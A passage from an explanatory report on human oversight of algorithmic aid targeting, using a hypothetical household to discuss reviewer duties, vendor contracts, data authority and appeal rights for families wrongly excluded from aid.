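| Humanitarian Leadership Academy guide | Voluntary | A person with relevant knowledge can change the result | Every override | A way to contest the decision "where possible" |
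| Vinck and Pham | Voluntary proposal | A person can reverse the decision | Inputs and outputs | An appeal, without which the agency should not use the system |

### Turning the academy's guide into written duties

The academy produced its guide with Data Friendly Space, the developer of GANNET. It is for information only, but its advice is specific enough to put in a job description. For household F's charity, the duties might be:

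- Decision points: a person must check the results before each list goes to the payment company, and again after every software update.
- Matched reviewers: a data analyst compares the rankings before and after an update, while a protection specialist reads the files of families with a recent death or a disabled member, including families below the cut-off.
- Easy overrides: the reviewer can restore household F without a manager's approval, and the charity holds some places back so that no other family has to lose one.
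- Documentation: the reviewer records the model's recommendation, the final decision and the fact that justified the change.

A reviewer who can easily override the algorithm can also easily make a wrong change, so the charity should visit a sample of families whose results the reviewer changed. It might also ask for a second opinion before removing a family from the aid list, since wrongly taking away food is usually worse than wrongly providing it.

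The Humanitarian Leadership Academy also advises checking a result more carefully when it looks surprising or suspiciously neat. This is more useful than its claim that checking always takes less time than is lost by acting on a flawed finding. That claim is untrue when a visit costs more than the payment.

The record should also include how many cases the reviewer had, how much time they had and which documents they could open. This would help protect reviewers from being blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. If household F later complained, an investigator could see that the officer had one afternoon to review 3,000 names and could not open the rejected files. The investigator would then have good reason to question whoever set that schedule.

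### What a contract can secure

A contract is binding, and the charity can negotiate it before anything goes wrong. Coppi recommends several terms that would have helped here, including financial penalties if an audit finds bias or unintended consequences. Contracts could also make the vendor disclose the other companies involved in its system and set rules for retiring the system safely. Donors could require the charity to obtain explanations of how the software works and to sign as few confidentiality agreements as possible.

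For household F, the charity would also need notice of any change that could affect scores, and access to the old version for comparison. Another useful clause would require the company to keep the version it used for each list and to help investigate complaints.

Contracts work best for software an organisation deliberately buys. They do not cover chatbots that staff adopt on their own, and Coppi points out that a charity may have to risk losing the service to refuse an unwanted update. An AI tool can also go unnoticed in a formal purchase. Ireland's justice department acquired Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in a larger contract for customer service software, so nobody assessed it in a separate tender. The minister said the department had checked it internally before using it, but when outside experts repeated the check, most of the chatbot's answers were wrong or misleading.

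A small charity also has little power to negotiate with a large technology company. Coppi concludes that careful buying cannot protect people's rights if the law does not. Several charities buying together might get better terms, but household F still could not enforce the charity's contract with the company.

Penalties also require evidence that something went wrong. Some of the experts Coppi interviewed said AI had caused no documented harm in humanitarian work, while others said nobody was systematically looking for it. Coppi wants donors to support a common system for reporting incidents. If another charity had reported the problem with blank boxes, household F's charity might have found it before sending out the money.

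### Authority over data and the right to appeal

Vinck and Pham, of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, argue that technical safeguards cannot settle who has authority over humanitarian data or what people receive when the data harms them. Encryption protects stored data, but the data generally has to be decrypted before a model can use it. Even after names are removed, someone can sometimes identify a person by combining datasets, and anonymous data can still support harmful conclusions about a whole community.

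Better encryption would leave open whether a company may use household F's answers to train another product, and who could refuse on the family's behalf. Asking for consent does not fully solve this, because a family that needs food can hardly refuse to register. Vinck and Pham therefore want organisations to have enforceable legal duties to limit the data they collect, delete data and respond to harm. They also want local organisations to have the authority to decide which systems agencies use and how much risk to accept. Consulting them in a workshop is not enough if a foreign agency or company still makes those decisions.

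They state that an agency should not use AI to determine who gets help unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human decision-maker has clear authority to reverse the result. Togo's hotline would probably have failed this test, since it could not correct a score. The 2026 aid cycle in Lebanon would probably fail too if its formula counted as AI, because the agencies kept the formula but dropped appeals.

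In an emergency, requiring a full appeals process before the first payment could delay food for everyone. Replacing the model with a lottery or a committee that allowed no appeals would not help household F either. It would be fairer to apply the condition to every method of choosing recipients, and to let agencies pay the first families while appeals continue, provided they set aside money for families whose appeals succeed.

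The cost of paying families who win appeals might be manageable. Suppose a $300,000 programme pays $100 each to 3,000 of 10,000 families. If 52% of the other 7,000 appealed and 3% of those appeals succeeded, the charity would need about $11,000 for 109 more families, less than 4% of its budget. That 3% is roughly the highest success rate consistent with the figures from WFP's food programme in Lebanon, but the rate might be higher if reviewers knew they had money to give. The charity would also have to pay people to review some 3,600 appeals.
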